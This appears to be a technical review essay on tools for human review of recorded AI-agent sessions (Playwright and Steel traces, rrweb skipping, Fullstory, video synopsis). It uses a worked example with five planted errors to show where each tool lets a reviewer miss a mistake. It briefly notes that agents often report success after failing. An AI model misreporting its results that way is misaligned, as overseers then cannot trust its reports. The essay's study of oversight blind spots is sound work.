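Steel's *Agent Traces* calls the resulting jump "frame-accurate". That describes how precisely the player can reach a given time, but the recorded time must also be correct. Wilson and Ryu (2026), in *Why we built Agent Traces*, describe this problem in an earlier design. After each click, their software queried the browser for the element at those coordinates. The extra request was slow enough to make the timeline drift under load, and the software began to miss the second event in a quick burst. They moved the recorder into the page, where it logs the element and the time as each event happens.

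Even a frame that exactly matches the time of a click can show the reviewer the wrong picture, because the page has not yet responded. A reviewer who selects the row for the click that opens the basket will see the previous page. Playwright deals with this by providing a separate *After* snapshot, but any tool that stores an "after" frame needs a rule for when to take it.

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests whether models can work out what happened between two desktop screenshots. The "before" image is the last frame before a fixed one-second window around the action, and the "after" image is the first frame after that window. A person checked each pair and kept it only if the two frames clearly pointed to one action. Of 2,732 pairs, 1,550 (57%) passed.

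A pair could be rejected for reasons other than late rendering, such as a notification appearing in the middle of an action or two different actions producing the same change. The 43% rejected is therefore not the share of frames captured too early, but it does suggest that a reviewer can't always connect an action to its effect from two frames a second apart.

Other systems choose the moment differently:

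- *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of web agents, pauses briefly after each action so that the page can load before the next screenshot. This makes the screenshots more reliable but slows the agent.
- Xie and colleagues search the video for the point where the picture stops changing, which works only when a full recording is available.
- *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of recorded desktop work, takes its "before" frame midway between two consecutive actions, so that the cursor has not yet reached its target.

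In the worked session, the midpoint rule would take a frame 1.5 seconds after the basket opened. That frame would show the delivery plan if the page had loaded by then.

### How Steel merges events into rows

A raw log of browser events is tedious to read. Typing a word produces one event per character, and an early version of Steel's log listed each event separately and identified clicks only by their coordinates.

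In the current version, each row describes one activity, such as "click on Sign in". Steel's *Timeline and exports* explains that a row also shows the page's address, the clock time and the time since the session began. Clicking a row moves the video to that moment, and the viewer highlights the matching row as the video plays. Markers on the progress bar show when the agent was active. Expanding a row shows a thumbnail and details of the element.

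Wilson and Ryu describe three rules for merging events:

- A burst of typing in one field becomes one row. Typing "apple" gives input(len=5).
- Two clicks on the same element within half a second become a double-click.
- A gap of more than ten seconds becomes a divider that gives its length.

Each rule can hide an error. The row for the wrong digit (C) would show how many characters the agent typed, which is probably the same for the wrong amount as for the right one. Two quick clicks on a "+" button might add two boxes of paper to the order but appear as a single double-click. If the warning (D) appeared during a long wait, the reviewer would see only a divider at that point in the list.

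Steel keeps the raw events, so a reviewer can check them and the company can change its grouping rules without losing data. But a reviewer has to suspect that a row is wrong before checking the events behind it. Playwright leaves grouping to the developer, who can name a set of actions. That works for a script written in advance, but an agent chooses its actions as it goes.

Steel's *Agent Traces* uses events from the browser instead of the agent's own account, which makes it a better source than the agent's final message. Its documentation advertises "Two clicks instead of ten minutes of scrubbing" but reports no measurements. The claim is plausible for an error that has its own row, but it doesn't cover how long a reviewer would need to find an error without one, or whether they would find it at all.

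### BrowserOS and Cua

BrowserOS makes a browser that agents can control, and it stores recordings on the user's computer. For each session, a reviewer can see the agent's tool calls in order, with their inputs, their results and, for most steps, a screenshot. A separate replay rebuilds the page as it changed, and clicking a step in the list beside it moves the replay to that action.

The replay leaves out cursor movements and the contents of canvas elements. If the spreadsheet in the worked session drew its cells on a canvas, the replay would not show the wrong digit, but a step screenshot might.

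BrowserOS records each tab separately, and each recording has its own starting time. If the agent opened the spreadsheet in a second tab 25 minutes into the worked session, three minutes into that tab's recording would be 28 minutes into the session. The reviewer has to switch recordings to compare the spreadsheet with the order confirmation, and also has to allow for the 25-minute difference to find what the shop's page showed at a given moment in the spreadsheet.

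Cua makes tools for building computer-use agents. *Trajectory Viewer for Cua* (DuPont, 2025) describes a slider that moves from step to step, next to the screenshot the agent received and the details of its action. The slider is indexed by action and has no positions between screenshots, so a reviewer could miss a warning that appeared only between them.

The viewer in Cua's *Agent traces* also displays the agent's reasoning where it is available, which VeriCUA would class as asserted evidence.

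Cua's *Demonstrations, skills, and trajectories* compares three recording systems. In one of them, Cua Driver, replaying a session means carrying out the recorded actions again. This can be useful for testing software, but replaying the worked session could order another ten boxes of paper. A reviewer can avoid this by reading the files directly. Cua Driver creates a folder for each action with the screen's state before and after it, and Cua also explains how to record the display.

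### Playwright traces of agent sessions

Agents can also produce the same kind of trace as browser tests. Playwright has a server that lets an agent control a browser through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. Playwright's *Tracing* describes two tools on this server, one to start a trace and one to stop it. The trace opens in Trace Viewer, with the usual snapshots, network requests and console messages.

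In the documentation's example, a user reports a problem with a shop's checkout. The agent starts a trace, opens the basket, fills in a name, address and postcode, and continues to payment. The page then displays "Payment processing failed", and the console shows an error about a missing card number. The agent stops the trace so the development team can examine it.

This example suits the viewer well because the website produced an error when it failed. In the worked session, the shop accepted the order, so neither the page nor the console would be likely to show an error about the delivery plan.

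The agent also decides when to start the trace, so the trace leaves out anything that happened earlier. The command-line version of Playwright's *Tracing* has an option to save a trace of every session automatically, which is safer for review.

A newer option makes small elements easier to read. According to Playwright's *Release notes*, since version 1.63 a trace can include both a screenshot and an aria snapshot for every action. An aria snapshot is a text outline of the page that lists elements by role and name, much as a screen reader announces them. Trace Viewer can show the two side by side, and hovering over an item in the outline highlights it in the screenshot.

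### Test assertions and agent goals

An assertion is a line in a test that states what should be true at that point, such as "the basket contains one item". If the condition is false, the test fails, and Trace Viewer can mark the place in red. The developer has already written down the expected result, so the viewer doesn't have to infer it.

An agent session normally has no such lines. Even when a developer's own code checks results, the trace may not include the checks. According to Playwright's *Tracing* API reference, traces started directly from a script contain browser operations and network activity but no test assertions. Playwright recommends using its test runner to record all three.

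Without assertions, a viewer can still flag technical errors, such as a missing button or a refused request. But a click can succeed technically and still be wrong. For example, Playwright may find a button, wait until it is visible and enabled, and click it, even though the button adds the wrong product to the basket.

Session labels have the same problem. In BrowserOS, "Done" means the agent finished cleanly, and "Failed" means something produced an error during the run. The worked session would probably be labeled "Done". Technical errors can also be harmless. An agent might try to click a menu that has just closed, receive an error, reopen the menu and continue correctly. A reviewer who goes only to the red rows could spend time on that recovery and never look at the order.

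Wilson and Ryu acknowledge that a trace can show a click on "Sign in" without showing whether the agent intended it or whether the run worked. They suggest that agents should report whether they succeeded, and that developers could compare several runs of the same task to see where they differ.

The first suggestion is weak on its own, because agents often report success after failing, as the OSReward study found. Comparing runs could reveal the delivery plan if it appeared in only one of them. But the renewal box (B) would be ticked by default every time, so it would look like a normal part of the procedure. Repeating a purchase to compare the recordings would also be expensive unless the shop had a test site.

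Someone could write assertions for an agent's task. For the worked session, they might include:

- The order contains ten boxes of paper.
- The total is under $300.
- The amount in the spreadsheet matches the order confirmation.
- The saved file contains that amount.

The third would catch the wrong digit, and the fourth would catch the failed save (E). None of them would catch the delivery plan or the renewal box as long as the total stayed under $300, and the Universal Verifier's criteria could miss them for the same reason.

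A developer can spend an afternoon writing assertions for a test because it may run thousands of times, but a user has little reason to write them for a task the agent will perform once.

### The five errors in a step-by-step viewer

Suppose the shop and the spreadsheet in the worked session both run in a browser, and a reviewer opens the session in a viewer with all of Playwright's panels. The trace contains no assertions.

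| Error | Action list | Snapshots around actions | Other panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delivery plan | A row only if the agent added the plan itself | Visible in the basket | Network data may list it |
| B: renewal box | No row | Visible on the checkout page, already ticked | The order request may include it |
| C: wrong digit | A successful typing action | Visible in the spreadsheet | No error |
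| D: warning | No row | Only if a snapshot falls within the 4 seconds | The film strip may show it |
| E: failed save | A successful save command | No visible difference | A failed request, if the browser sent one |

The labels in the action list could help a reviewer spot the delivery plan, because a row naming a "delivery plan" button would stand out in an order for paper. If the shop added the plan automatically, the list would have no such row, and the reviewer would have to notice the plan in the basket.

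The renewal box has no row in the action list, so a reviewer reading down the list would go from opening the checkout page to placing the order, and both actions would look successful. The aria snapshot could help by showing the 20-pixel-wide box as a named line of text, and the data the browser sent with the order might also include the renewal. But nothing in the action list would direct the reviewer to either.

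The viewer can take the reviewer to the moment the agent typed the wrong digit into the cell, but the typing action will look normal. The warning is harder to reach through the list because it appeared while the agent was waiting, so the reviewer would have to look at the film strip between two rows.

Every row around the failed save would look successful, because neither the typing nor the save command produced an error. The before and after snapshots would look the same, but they might also do so after a successful save. Pillai and colleagues point out that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar.

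Their benchmark also shows that some keyboard commands are hard to identify from frames alone. Given the frames before and after an action, the best of eight models identified the exact keys for only 46% of keyboard commands. The action list solves this problem by recording the command, but it doesn't show whether it worked.

A reviewer could find the failure in the Network panel if the browser sent a save request and the server rejected it. If the spreadsheet failed before sending anything, the panel would show no failed request, and the reviewer would need to open the file.

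## Skipping inactivity and marking events in web session replay

Companies record visits to their websites to see where customers get stuck. A visitor may spend much of a session reading or away from the computer, so players for these recordings can speed through stretches without input. They can also mark moments that seem important, such as errors. Both features look useful for agent recordings, since the agent in the worked session spends most of its time waiting.

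### How the rrweb player skips a gap

rrweb is an open-source recorder and player for web pages, and its listed users include Sentry and Datadog. Like Cloudflare's session replay, it stores changes to the page instead of video. The project's maintainer, yz-yu, in *How does session replay work Part3*, explains that the player applies each change when a timer reaches its timestamp. To fast-forward, the player runs the timer faster.

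The code of version 0.7.10, which Socket shows in a comparison with the version before it, contains the whole rule for skipping:

1. After each event, the player looks for the next one that counts as activity. Moving the mouse, clicking, touching, scrolling, resizing the window and changing a form field all count. Changes to the page do not.
2. If that activity is more than 10 seconds × the current playback speed away, the player starts to skip.
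3. It sets the skipping speed to min(round(gap ÷ 5 seconds), 360).
4. When it reaches the activity, it returns to the previous speed.

That version is old, but rrweb's guide also gives 10 seconds as the default threshold, and the release notes for rrweb 2.0 list no change to the rule. The guide lists skipping as off by default.

The formula makes nearly every gap take about 5 seconds to watch. A one-minute wait plays at 12 times normal speed and a ten-minute wait at 120 times. Only gaps of more than half an hour take noticeably longer, because the speed is capped at 360 times normal.

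The threshold rises with playback speed because a faster player gets through short gaps quickly. At double speed, the player skips only gaps longer than 20 seconds, which would still take the reviewer more than 10 seconds to watch.

The rrweb player, a separate package, adds a switch for skipping inactivity, a progress bar that shows inactive periods in grey, and playback speeds of 1x, 2x, 4x and 8x. Other software can detect when a skip starts and ends, so a review tool could list every period the player fast-forwarded through.

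### How much time it saves

Removing all 25 minutes of waiting from the worked session leaves 15 minutes, or 7.5 at double speed. With rrweb's rule, the time saved depends on how the waiting is divided. The table gives the total viewing time in minutes, assuming the waits are equal and the agent is active the rest of the time.

| Waiting time | All waits removed | rrweb, normal speed | rrweb, double speed |
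|---|---|---|---|
| 25 waits of 60 seconds | 15 | 17.1 | 9.6 |
| 100 waits of 15 seconds | 15 | 23.3 | 20 |
| 160 waits of 9.4 seconds | 15 | 40 | 20 |

In the last row, the waiting is spread evenly over the agent's 160 actions, so each wait falls just below the threshold and the player skips nothing. In the middle row, doubling the speed saves only about 3 minutes, because the player no longer skips 15-second waits.

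A threshold of 10 seconds makes sense for people, who may leave a page open while they do something else. Recordings of agents need a different setting, because an agent may pause briefly before almost every action. If the threshold were lowered to 5 seconds, the skipping speed would have to change too, because the formula would play 9.4-second waits at only twice normal speed, for a total of 27.5 minutes.

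### What counts as activity

Commercial players use similar rules but differ in the details. According to Fullstory's *What makes a user active vs inactive?*, a stretch counts as inactive once four seconds have passed since the last action, and the timeline shows it in yellow. Propel Commerce's *Why is the replayer fast forwarding or skipping parts of the replay?* describes a player for recordings of online shoppers that skips by default, which the article's title suggests viewers may not expect.

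| Player | Activity | Length of gap |
|---|---|---|
| rrweb | Mouse, touch, scrolling, window size, form fields | More than 10 seconds at normal speed |
| Fullstory | Mouse, keyboard, touch, scrolling, moving to another page | 4 seconds |
| Propel Commerce | Movements such as moving the mouse or clicking | Not stated |

In rrweb 0.7.10, typing counts as activity only if it changes a standard form field. A shortcut such as Ctrl+S does not itself produce an activity event, and typing into an editor built from other page elements is recorded only as a page change, not as activity. If the spreadsheet in the worked session is such an editor, and the agent uses only the keyboard for more than 10 seconds, the player could fast-forward through both the wrong digit (C) and the save command (E). Fullstory's rule would count both as activity.

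rrweb can also count something the user didn't do. When a script on the page changes a form field, the recorder logs the change as input, which can end a skip. This could help a reviewer if the shop's script ticked the renewal box (B) after the page had loaded. In the worked session, the box is already ticked when the page arrives, so there is no such event.

### What a gap in input can hide

When an agent stops clicking, the model may be computing its next action, a page may be loading, or a background process such as a file export may be running. The screen can change during any of these. The agent can miss a message that appears and disappears between screenshots, so the reviewer may be the only one who could notice it. A player that skips periods without input would skip these changes.

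The warning (D) shows what is at stake. Suppose it appears 30 seconds into a 60-second wait and stays for 4 seconds.

| Method | Time to watch the wait | Warning on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all time without input | 0 seconds | Never |
| rrweb's rule | 5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Play the whole recording at 8 times normal speed | 7.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| rrweb's rule, with page changes also counting as activity | 14.2 seconds | 4 seconds |

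rrweb fast-forwards instead of cutting, so the warning does at least flash up. In a wait of more than 20 minutes it might not, because the player could add it to the page and remove it again between two updates of a typical display.

The stricter rule splits the wait at the two moments when the page changes. It speeds through the 30 seconds before the warning and the 26 seconds after it, and plays the warning at normal speed. This adds about 9 seconds to the review. Some products already record the data for such a rule. Datadog's *Browser Session Replay*, for example, describes a recorder based on rrweb that logs page changes alongside clicks and other input.

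The stricter rule saves less time on pages that keep changing while nothing important happens. If a countdown or progress message updated every second during half of the waiting time, the stricter rule would keep 12.5 minutes that the input rule speeds through. Ignoring repeated changes to the same element would recover most of that time, but it could hide an error message that replaced the progress message.

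The stricter rule also depends on what the recorder captures. rrweb does not record canvas elements by default, so a warning drawn on a canvas would leave no page change to detect. In continuous video, the 1% pixel threshold would detect the warning.

A still screen can be worth watching. Suppose the checkout page stays unchanged for 20 seconds while the model generates its next action, placing the order. The reviewer's best chance to read the page and notice the renewal box is during that pause, but either rule shortens it to 5 seconds. rrweb doesn't skip the delivery plan (A), because it is on screen for only 3 seconds between two clicks, and that gap is too short to trigger skipping.

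### Markers for errors and frustration

Event markers pick out actions that may need attention, whereas skipping inactivity gives every action the same importance. With rrweb, developers can add their own events to a recording and choose how the player displays each type. Fullstory's 2026 tools for AI review also provide a map of where in a session errors cluster and where visitors meet "friction", or signs of difficulty.

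A burst of clicks in the same place, often called a rage click, is a common sign of difficulty. It suggests that a visitor expected a response and got none. Rage clicks are a less reliable sign for agents. An agent that needs ten boxes of paper may correctly click a "+" button nine times in one batch, which looks like frustration. A stuck agent may click the same dead button every 15 seconds, too slowly to count as a burst. A better signal for agents might be the same action repeated with no change on the screen.

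Markers of difficulty would also miss the delivery plan, the renewal box and the wrong digit, because none of them hinders the agent. As in Playwright's viewer, the failed save or the warning would get an error marker only if the browser or the page reported an error.

### Reviewers with machine-made markers

The best evidence on how markers affect reviewers comes from usability testing, where people think aloud while trying out a product. In *VisTA* (2020), Fan, Wu and colleagues trained a model to detect when participants in recorded sessions had run into a problem. The model used the words in each short segment of speech, along with signs such as negative comments, questions and unusual pitch.

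About 76% of the segments it marked contained a problem, and it marked 70% of the segments that had one. A reviewer who looked only at the markers would miss the other 30%.

Thirty usability professionals, in three groups of ten, reviewed the same three videos. Each video showed one person using a different product: a museum website, a universal remote control or a coffee machine. One group had no markers, one had a timeline with markers, and one had the markers and a display of the speech signals they were based on. The table shows the average number of problems each reviewer reported.

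| Group | Website | Remote control | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| Markers | 5.9 | 7.1 | 18.2 |
| Markers and speech signals | 6.7 | 8.4 | 21.2 |

Reviewers with markers reported more problems in every video, but the difference was statistically significant only for the coffee machine video, and only between the group with both aids and the group with neither. That video was the longest and came last, so its length or the reviewers' practice with the tool could explain why the markers helped more there.

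These figures count reported problems, so they don't show how many of the extra ones were real. The model may also have done better than it would on a new product, because the videos came from the same collection of recordings as its training data.

Reviewers generally went through each video once or twice rather than just jumping from marker to marker, and those with markers paused more often. In the coffee machine video, the group without markers paused 7.6 times on average, and the two groups with markers paused about 17 times. Several reviewers said their attention drifted during long recordings and the markers brought it back.

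Some reviewers also listened more carefully to the unmarked stretches, in case the model had missed something. On a seven-point scale, reviewers who could see the speech signals gave a median rating of 5 for agreement that the marked problems were real and 3 for agreement that the unmarked stretches were free of problems. Seeing the signals helped them work out what the model could miss, such as a problem visible only in the picture.

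This is encouraging, but it comes mostly from what people said about their own attention. The totals don't show how many problems each group found in unmarked stretches. After seeing 17 markers on the coffee machine video, one reviewer decided to look for "big, overarching issues, instead of small little things". A reviewer who approached the worked session that way could easily miss a 20-pixel box.

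The time limit also matters, because reviewers had up to three times the length of each video and so had time to check the unmarked parts. A reviewer using markers to get through a 40-minute recording in 5 minutes would not have time to do this.

The model's method is also hard to apply to agents. People in usability tests often know they are confused and say so. An agent's written reasoning is the closest equivalent, but if the agent types a wrong digit and its reasoning shows no doubt, the model has nothing to detect. *CoUX* (2021), a later tool for usability recordings, lets several reviewers discuss the problems they find and adds visual signals to the speech and text. The visual signals would still be available in an agent recording.

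### Letting an AI inspect the replay

In 2026, Fullstory began selling tools that let a customer's AI agent inspect recorded visits. The agent starts with a map of the session. It can then move to a particular time, compare two moments, or examine one kind of evidence, such as the picture, the network requests or a text outline of the page.

Fullstory argues that a summary written at the start "compresses too early". In its example, a summary correctly reports that a user struggled at checkout but omits the cause, a field missing from a server's response two events before a crash. An investigator with only the summary cannot recover that detail. Fullstory also argues against giving the model every frame, because a thousand nearly identical images waste its attention when only three of them matter.

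Haberle (2026), in *Agentic Session Review*, adds that summaries built from event logs contain made-up explanations of what happened between events and omit things the log never recorded, such as a loading spinner. Haberle is a marketing executive at Fullstory, and neither page gives measurements showing that the company's tools find more problems than a person or another method would.

The argument about early summaries is sound, since step descriptions in tutorials can hide errors in the same way. Independent evidence also supports starting with an outline and then examining particular moments. The automated judge SeekJudge works this way, and it got worse at finding wrong steps without its questions about individual screenshots.

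However, a map is also a summary. If it directs the AI towards errors and friction, the AI has little reason to open the basket when an order went through smoothly. Fullstory says the evidence is "one tool call away", but the AI still has to make that call. The map therefore suits someone who knows that a checkout is failing and wants the cause. A reviewer who wants to know whether an apparently successful session went wrong would do better to have the AI check the basket, the checkout page and the saved file every time.

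Haberle also claims that an AI examines the five-thousandth session as carefully as the first, while a person's attention fades. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) provides some independent evidence from a related task, comparing an AI with five experts at finding usability problems in apps. The experts' performance fell by 31.6% over the evaluation, while the AI's stayed about the same. The estimate of the experts' decline is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 60%. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, since the experts also wrote less when a problem resembled one they had already described.

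The AI found more problems overall, including small layout differences that the experts missed, but it had trouble recognising some parts of the interface. That weakness could repeat across thousands of sessions. For example, if the AI can't tell a ticked box from an empty one, it will miss the renewal in every order it reviews.

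## Condensing surveillance and medical video

A security camera may run all day and record only a few minutes of movement. Pritch, Rav-Acha and Peleg write in *Nonchronological video synopsis and indexing* that most captured video is never watched. A player can shorten a recording by skipping the empty stretches. Video synopsis shortens it further by playing events from different hours at the same time.

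### How video synopsis works

*Making a Long Video Short* (Rav-Acha, Pritch and Peleg, 2006) illustrates the idea with a recording in which a person walks along the ground and a bird later flies past. The synopsis shows both at once because they occupy different parts of the frame. It changes when each appears, but not where it appears or how it moves.

Pritch, Rav-Acha and colleagues, in *Webcam Synopsis*, extend the method to cameras that never stop recording:

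1. The software builds a background image for each moment by taking the median colour of every pixel over about four minutes. This removes anything that is just passing through.
2. It marks the pixels that differ enough from the background as active. It then joins neighbouring active pixels, both across the picture and from frame to frame, into a *tube*, the shape an object traces through space and time.
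3. It stores each tube with a pointer to its original time.
4. When a user asks for the past day in one minute, it chooses which tubes to show and when each one starts.
5. It pastes the chosen tubes onto a time-lapse of the background, which takes more of its frames from busy periods.

In one example, this condensed two days at a quiet airport into a minute.

### The energy function

The fourth step is an optimisation problem. The software looks for the arrangement with the lowest total cost, or energy:

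*E* = Σ lost(*b*) + Σ [*α* × order(*b*, *b*′) + *β* × collision(*b*, *b*′)].

The first sum covers single tubes and the second covers pairs. The user sets the weights *α* and *β*. The three costs are:

- **Lost activity** is the total activity of a tube that the synopsis leaves out, or of the missing part if it shows only some of the tube. A pixel's activity is its colour difference from the background.
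- **Collision** multiplies the activity of two tubes wherever they overlap in the synopsis, and adds up the results.
- **Broken order** is zero if two tubes start as far apart in the synopsis as they did in the original. Otherwise it is a constant, *C*, multiplied by a closeness factor, *d*.

If the two tubes are on screen together in the synopsis, *d* = exp(−distance ÷ *σ*(space)), where distance is the shortest distance between them. If one ends before the other begins, *d* = exp(−gap ÷ *σ*(time)). The two *σ* values determine how quickly the penalty fades.

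The full version also penalizes pasting a tube onto a background that doesn't match its edges. The 2006 version penalized lost activity, overlap and synopsis length, and treated order as optional.

In an invented example, a camera films a pavement and a road for an hour. Two people cross the pavement at different times, and a car drives past. Each event lasts 10 seconds. The synopsis is also 10 seconds long, so any events it shows in full must start together.

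For simplicity, each active pixel counts as 1, and activity, overlap and penalties are in thousands. The first person has an activity of 100, the second 80 and the car 60. The two people take the same path and would overlap by 50. Let *α* = 1 and *C* = 20. The people touch, so *d* = 1 and changing their relative timing adds a penalty of 20. The car stays 200 pixels from both people. With *σ*(space) = 100, *d* is e⁻², or about 0.14, so changing the car's timing relative to either person adds a penalty of 2.7.

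| Events shown | Lost activity | Broken order | Collision | Total, *β* = 1 | Total, *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 25.4 | 50 | **75.4** | 125.4 |
| First person and car | 80 | 2.7 | 0 | 82.7 | **82.7** |
| Second person and car | 100 | 2.7 | 0 | 102.7 | 102.7 |
| Both people | 60 | 20 | 50 | 130 | 180 |

With *β* = 1, the optimal synopsis shows everything and lets the two people overlap. Doubling *β* makes the penalty for overlap larger than the penalty for omitting the second person, so the optimal synopsis leaves that person out, with no sign to the viewer that anyone is missing.

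For surveillance, Rav-Acha and colleagues also describe a "lossless" version, which keeps all the activity the software detected and lets the synopsis run longer. This would be safer for a reviewer. They admit that a synopsis can look awkward to an inexperienced viewer. Both papers demonstrate the method on example videos, but neither measures how many events people notice in a synopsis.

### Adaptive fast-forward

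Adaptive fast-forward keeps events in order and varies only the speed. *Learning a Visual Attention Model for Adaptive Fast-Forward in Video Surveillance*, by Höferlin, Pflüger and colleagues, says that a constant high speed gives camera operators too much to watch in busy periods and bores them in quiet ones. Adaptive players therefore score each frame for relevance and slow down when the score is high.

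A simple version of the rule is

speed at time *t* = *s* ÷ *r*(*t*),

where *s* is the overall speed-up and *r*(*t*) is the relevance, scaled to average 1 over the recording. If *s* is 10, a frame with a relevance of 5 plays at twice normal speed, and one with a relevance of 0.2 plays at 50 times.

The difficulty is measuring relevance. One method measures movement, and another measures how much new information each frame adds to the last. Höferlin, Pflüger and colleagues instead trained a model to predict where people look, using eye-tracking data from nine viewers.

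The researchers compared the three measures on four surveillance clips. All three worked on two ordinary airport scenes. The movement measure failed when the researchers added visual noise, and both older measures failed on a dark, grainy night recording. The attention model gave sensible scores on all four clips. But the comparison covered only the relevance scores, so it doesn't show whether viewers would miss fewer events.

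The researchers also removed some deliberate watching from the training data. Viewers often rested their eyes on spots with a good overview of the scene, from which they could catch changes in their peripheral vision, but nothing at those spots had attracted the eye. Someone reviewing an agent's recording may have similar habits, such as watching the order total while other parts of the page change.

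### What viewers notice at high speed

Kurzhals tested detection directly in *Fast-Forward Video Visualization* (2012). The thesis links the problem with skipped frames to change blindness, people's tendency to miss even large changes when something interrupts their view. In a well-known experiment that Kurzhals describes, a stranger asked passers-by for directions, and another person took the stranger's place while a door passed between them. Only half noticed the switch.

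For the main test, Kurzhals added a walking cartoon figure to two surveillance videos and asked 24 people to press a buzzer whenever they saw it. They could still press up to two seconds after the figure disappeared.

| | Car park | Busy street |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | 15 min 16 s | 17 min 49 s |
| Stated speed | 20 times normal | 10 times normal |
| Viewing time | 57 s | 1 min 46 s |
| Appearances of the figure | 13 | 8 |

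The car park figures don't quite agree, since 57 seconds corresponds to 16 times normal speed.

Everyone watched both videos with four kinds of fast-forward. Frame skipping drops frames. Blending merges them, which blurs anything that moves. The third kind adds ghost images of an object's earlier positions, and the fourth adds arrows and trails that show where it is going and where it has been.

The score combined the share of buzzer presses that were correct with the share of appearances participants caught. In the car park video, frame skipping and ghost images scored significantly higher than blending or arrows. In the slower street video, the only significant difference was between frame skipping and blending. Some participants paid so much attention to the arrows and trails that they overlooked the figure between them.

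In what appears to be the published report of the same experiment, Höferlin and colleagues conclude that the ghost images help people identify objects. The thesis, however, reports no significant improvement over frame skipping. The simplest method did well in both accounts.

People can find a familiar target even when video plays very fast. In a pilot with four participants, most scores were close to 100% with the car park video playing at 16 times normal speed, so Kurzhals had to increase the speed and put figures in less obvious places to make the displays comparable.

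These results probably overstate how well a reviewer would do with an agent's recording. The participants knew exactly what the figure looked like, and some who saw the blended version late in the session had learned where it might appear and guessed. Kurzhals also replaced one participant who was overwhelmed by the street video. The score weighted false alarms and misses equally, though Kurzhals notes that misses should count for more in practice.

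All the detection tests ran at constant speed, so they can't show whether adaptive fast-forward helps. Kurzhals did test three ways of displaying the changing speed and found no significant differences in how people rated them. Many participants complained that a speedometer distracted them from the scene.

Kurzhals also cites a study in which Wildemuth and colleagues recommended showing at least one in every 64 frames. In the worked session, that would leave 375 frames, one for every 6.4 seconds. The delivery plan (A) would have only a 47% chance of appearing in any of these frames, so viewers could miss a brief error even at a rate that lets them follow the general content.

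### Reading video from a swallowed camera

Surveillance software can often use movement as a sign of importance, but this doesn't work for capsule endoscopy. The patient swallows a small camera that takes pictures as it passes through the gut, and a doctor later reviews hours of footage. The whole picture changes as the capsule moves, and a small lesion may appear in only a few frames.

Software can shorten the review of medical video by showing a sample of the frames, leaving out frames that look alike, or using a trained model to pick out frames that may show a lesion. As with keyframes, leaving out similar frames can lose small details.

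To measure how many lesions a quick reading misses, researchers need a reference diagnosis, a list of the lesions they treat as real. The choice of list can change the result considerably. For example, suppose patients have 100 lesions, of which a full reading finds 80, a quick reading finds 70, and both find 65.

| Reference diagnosis | Missed by full reading | Missed by quick reading |
|---|---|---|
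| All 100 lesions | 20% | 30% |
| The 85 that at least one reading found | 6% | 18% |
| The 80 that the full reading found | 0% | 19% |

The last two references make both methods look better than they are, because they leave out the 15 lesions that neither reading found. The last one also doesn't count the five lesions that only the quick reading found.

Tests of agent review face the same problem. If the reference for the worked session came from someone watching the whole video, it would omit the failed save (E), and researchers couldn't count that error as missed. They can avoid this by planting errors, as Kurzhals did with the cartoon figures.

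### Why screen events are hard to rearrange

Video synopsis works best when objects are small and independent. On an agent's screen, opening a page can replace the entire picture. The basket page in the worked session would become a tube covering all 2,073,600 pixels for 3 seconds, and any other page played at the same time would overlap it completely.

The software would then have to play the pages one after another, which saves no more time than cutting the waits. The alternative is to let them overlap. Pritch and colleagues handle overlaps by averaging the colours or keeping the more active pixel at each point, but either method would make two overlapping pages of text unreadable.

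The lost-activity cost also gives more weight to large changes. The warning (D) covers 40,000 pixels for 40 frames, or 1.6 million active pixels, again counting each as 1. Scrolling a full page for one second would produce up to 20.7 million. If the synopsis had room for only one of them, leaving out the warning would add about a thirteenth as much to this cost as leaving out the scroll. The webcam system is also more likely to delete tubes with little activity when storage runs out.

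The wrong digit (C) might not produce a tube. The background at each moment is a median of the minutes before and after it. If the spreadsheet stays in view and the digit remains once typed, the background changes at the same moment as the picture, so the two never differ and the software detects no activity.

Pritch and colleagues give special treatment to some lasting changes, such as a car that parks and becomes part of the background. When they gave these events extra weight in video of a quiet street, the synopsis showed mostly cars parking or pulling out. This would also suit agent recordings, where the lasting changes often matter most. But their method starts from a moving object, so it would need adapting to find a digit that appears without moving. One way would be to compare the background before and after each action.

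Even if the software found every event, moving events in time would make errors harder to explain. In the worked session, the agent sees the cost on the order confirmation and then types it incorrectly into the spreadsheet. If a synopsis shows the typing first, a reviewer could think the agent made up the number rather than miscopied it.

The penalty for broken order gives little protection against this. It adds the same constant whether the software shortens the gap between two events or reverses them, and it shrinks as the events move apart. With *σ*(time) = 5 seconds, the penalty for a confirmation 15 seconds after the typing would be only 5% of the full amount.

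The pasted background can also mislead, because it may come from a third moment. A warning from the shop could appear over the spreadsheet, and a reviewer might reasonably assume the spreadsheet had produced it. A synopsis could still work as an index, because it has pointers to the original times, but the reviewer would have to go back to the recording to learn what caused what.

Adaptive fast-forward avoids these problems by keeping events in order, but it can speed past on-screen messages too quickly to read. A person crossing a car park keeps moving while in view, whereas a warning appears all at once and then stays still while someone reads it. Suppose a player runs at normal speed when at least 1% of the pixels have changed since the previous frame, and at 20 times normal speed otherwise. If a warning lasts 4 seconds in a recording made at 10 frames per second, the player would show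 its first frame for a tenth of a second and speed through the other 39, so the warning would be visible for only about 0.3 seconds.

The eye-tracking model might not solve this. A version that used only edges and contrast within single frames did worse than chance at predicting where viewers looked, while features that measured change over time were the most useful. That makes sense for street scenes, but on a checkout page a reviewer needs to read text that isn't moving. A player for agent recordings should slow down for a few seconds after a change, long enough to read what has appeared.

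### Parallel tabs and repeated attempts

Playing events together may still help when they are independent. Suppose an agent compares the price of paper at three shops, spending 5 minutes on each in its own tab. A viewer could play the three tabs side by side in 5 minutes instead of 15. Each tab would keep its own order of events, and nothing would overlap on screen. The agent's choice of shop depends on all three tabs, so that part of the recording would have to play afterwards.

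This method suits the worked session less well. If the agent used the shop's tab for the first 25 minutes and the spreadsheet's tab for the last 15, playing both parts at once would shorten the review from 40 minutes to 25. But the spreadsheet entry depends on the order confirmation, and simultaneous playback would hide that connection, which a reviewer needs to check.

Repeated attempts at the same task are a better fit. If each attempt starts from a fresh account, one cannot affect another, so the viewer can shift whole recordings in time without hiding the cause of any event. It could line up five attempts at the moment each opens the basket, making it easier to compare runs as Wilson and Ryu suggest. If the attempts share an account, items left in the basket by one could affect the next, so the reviewer would need to see them in order.

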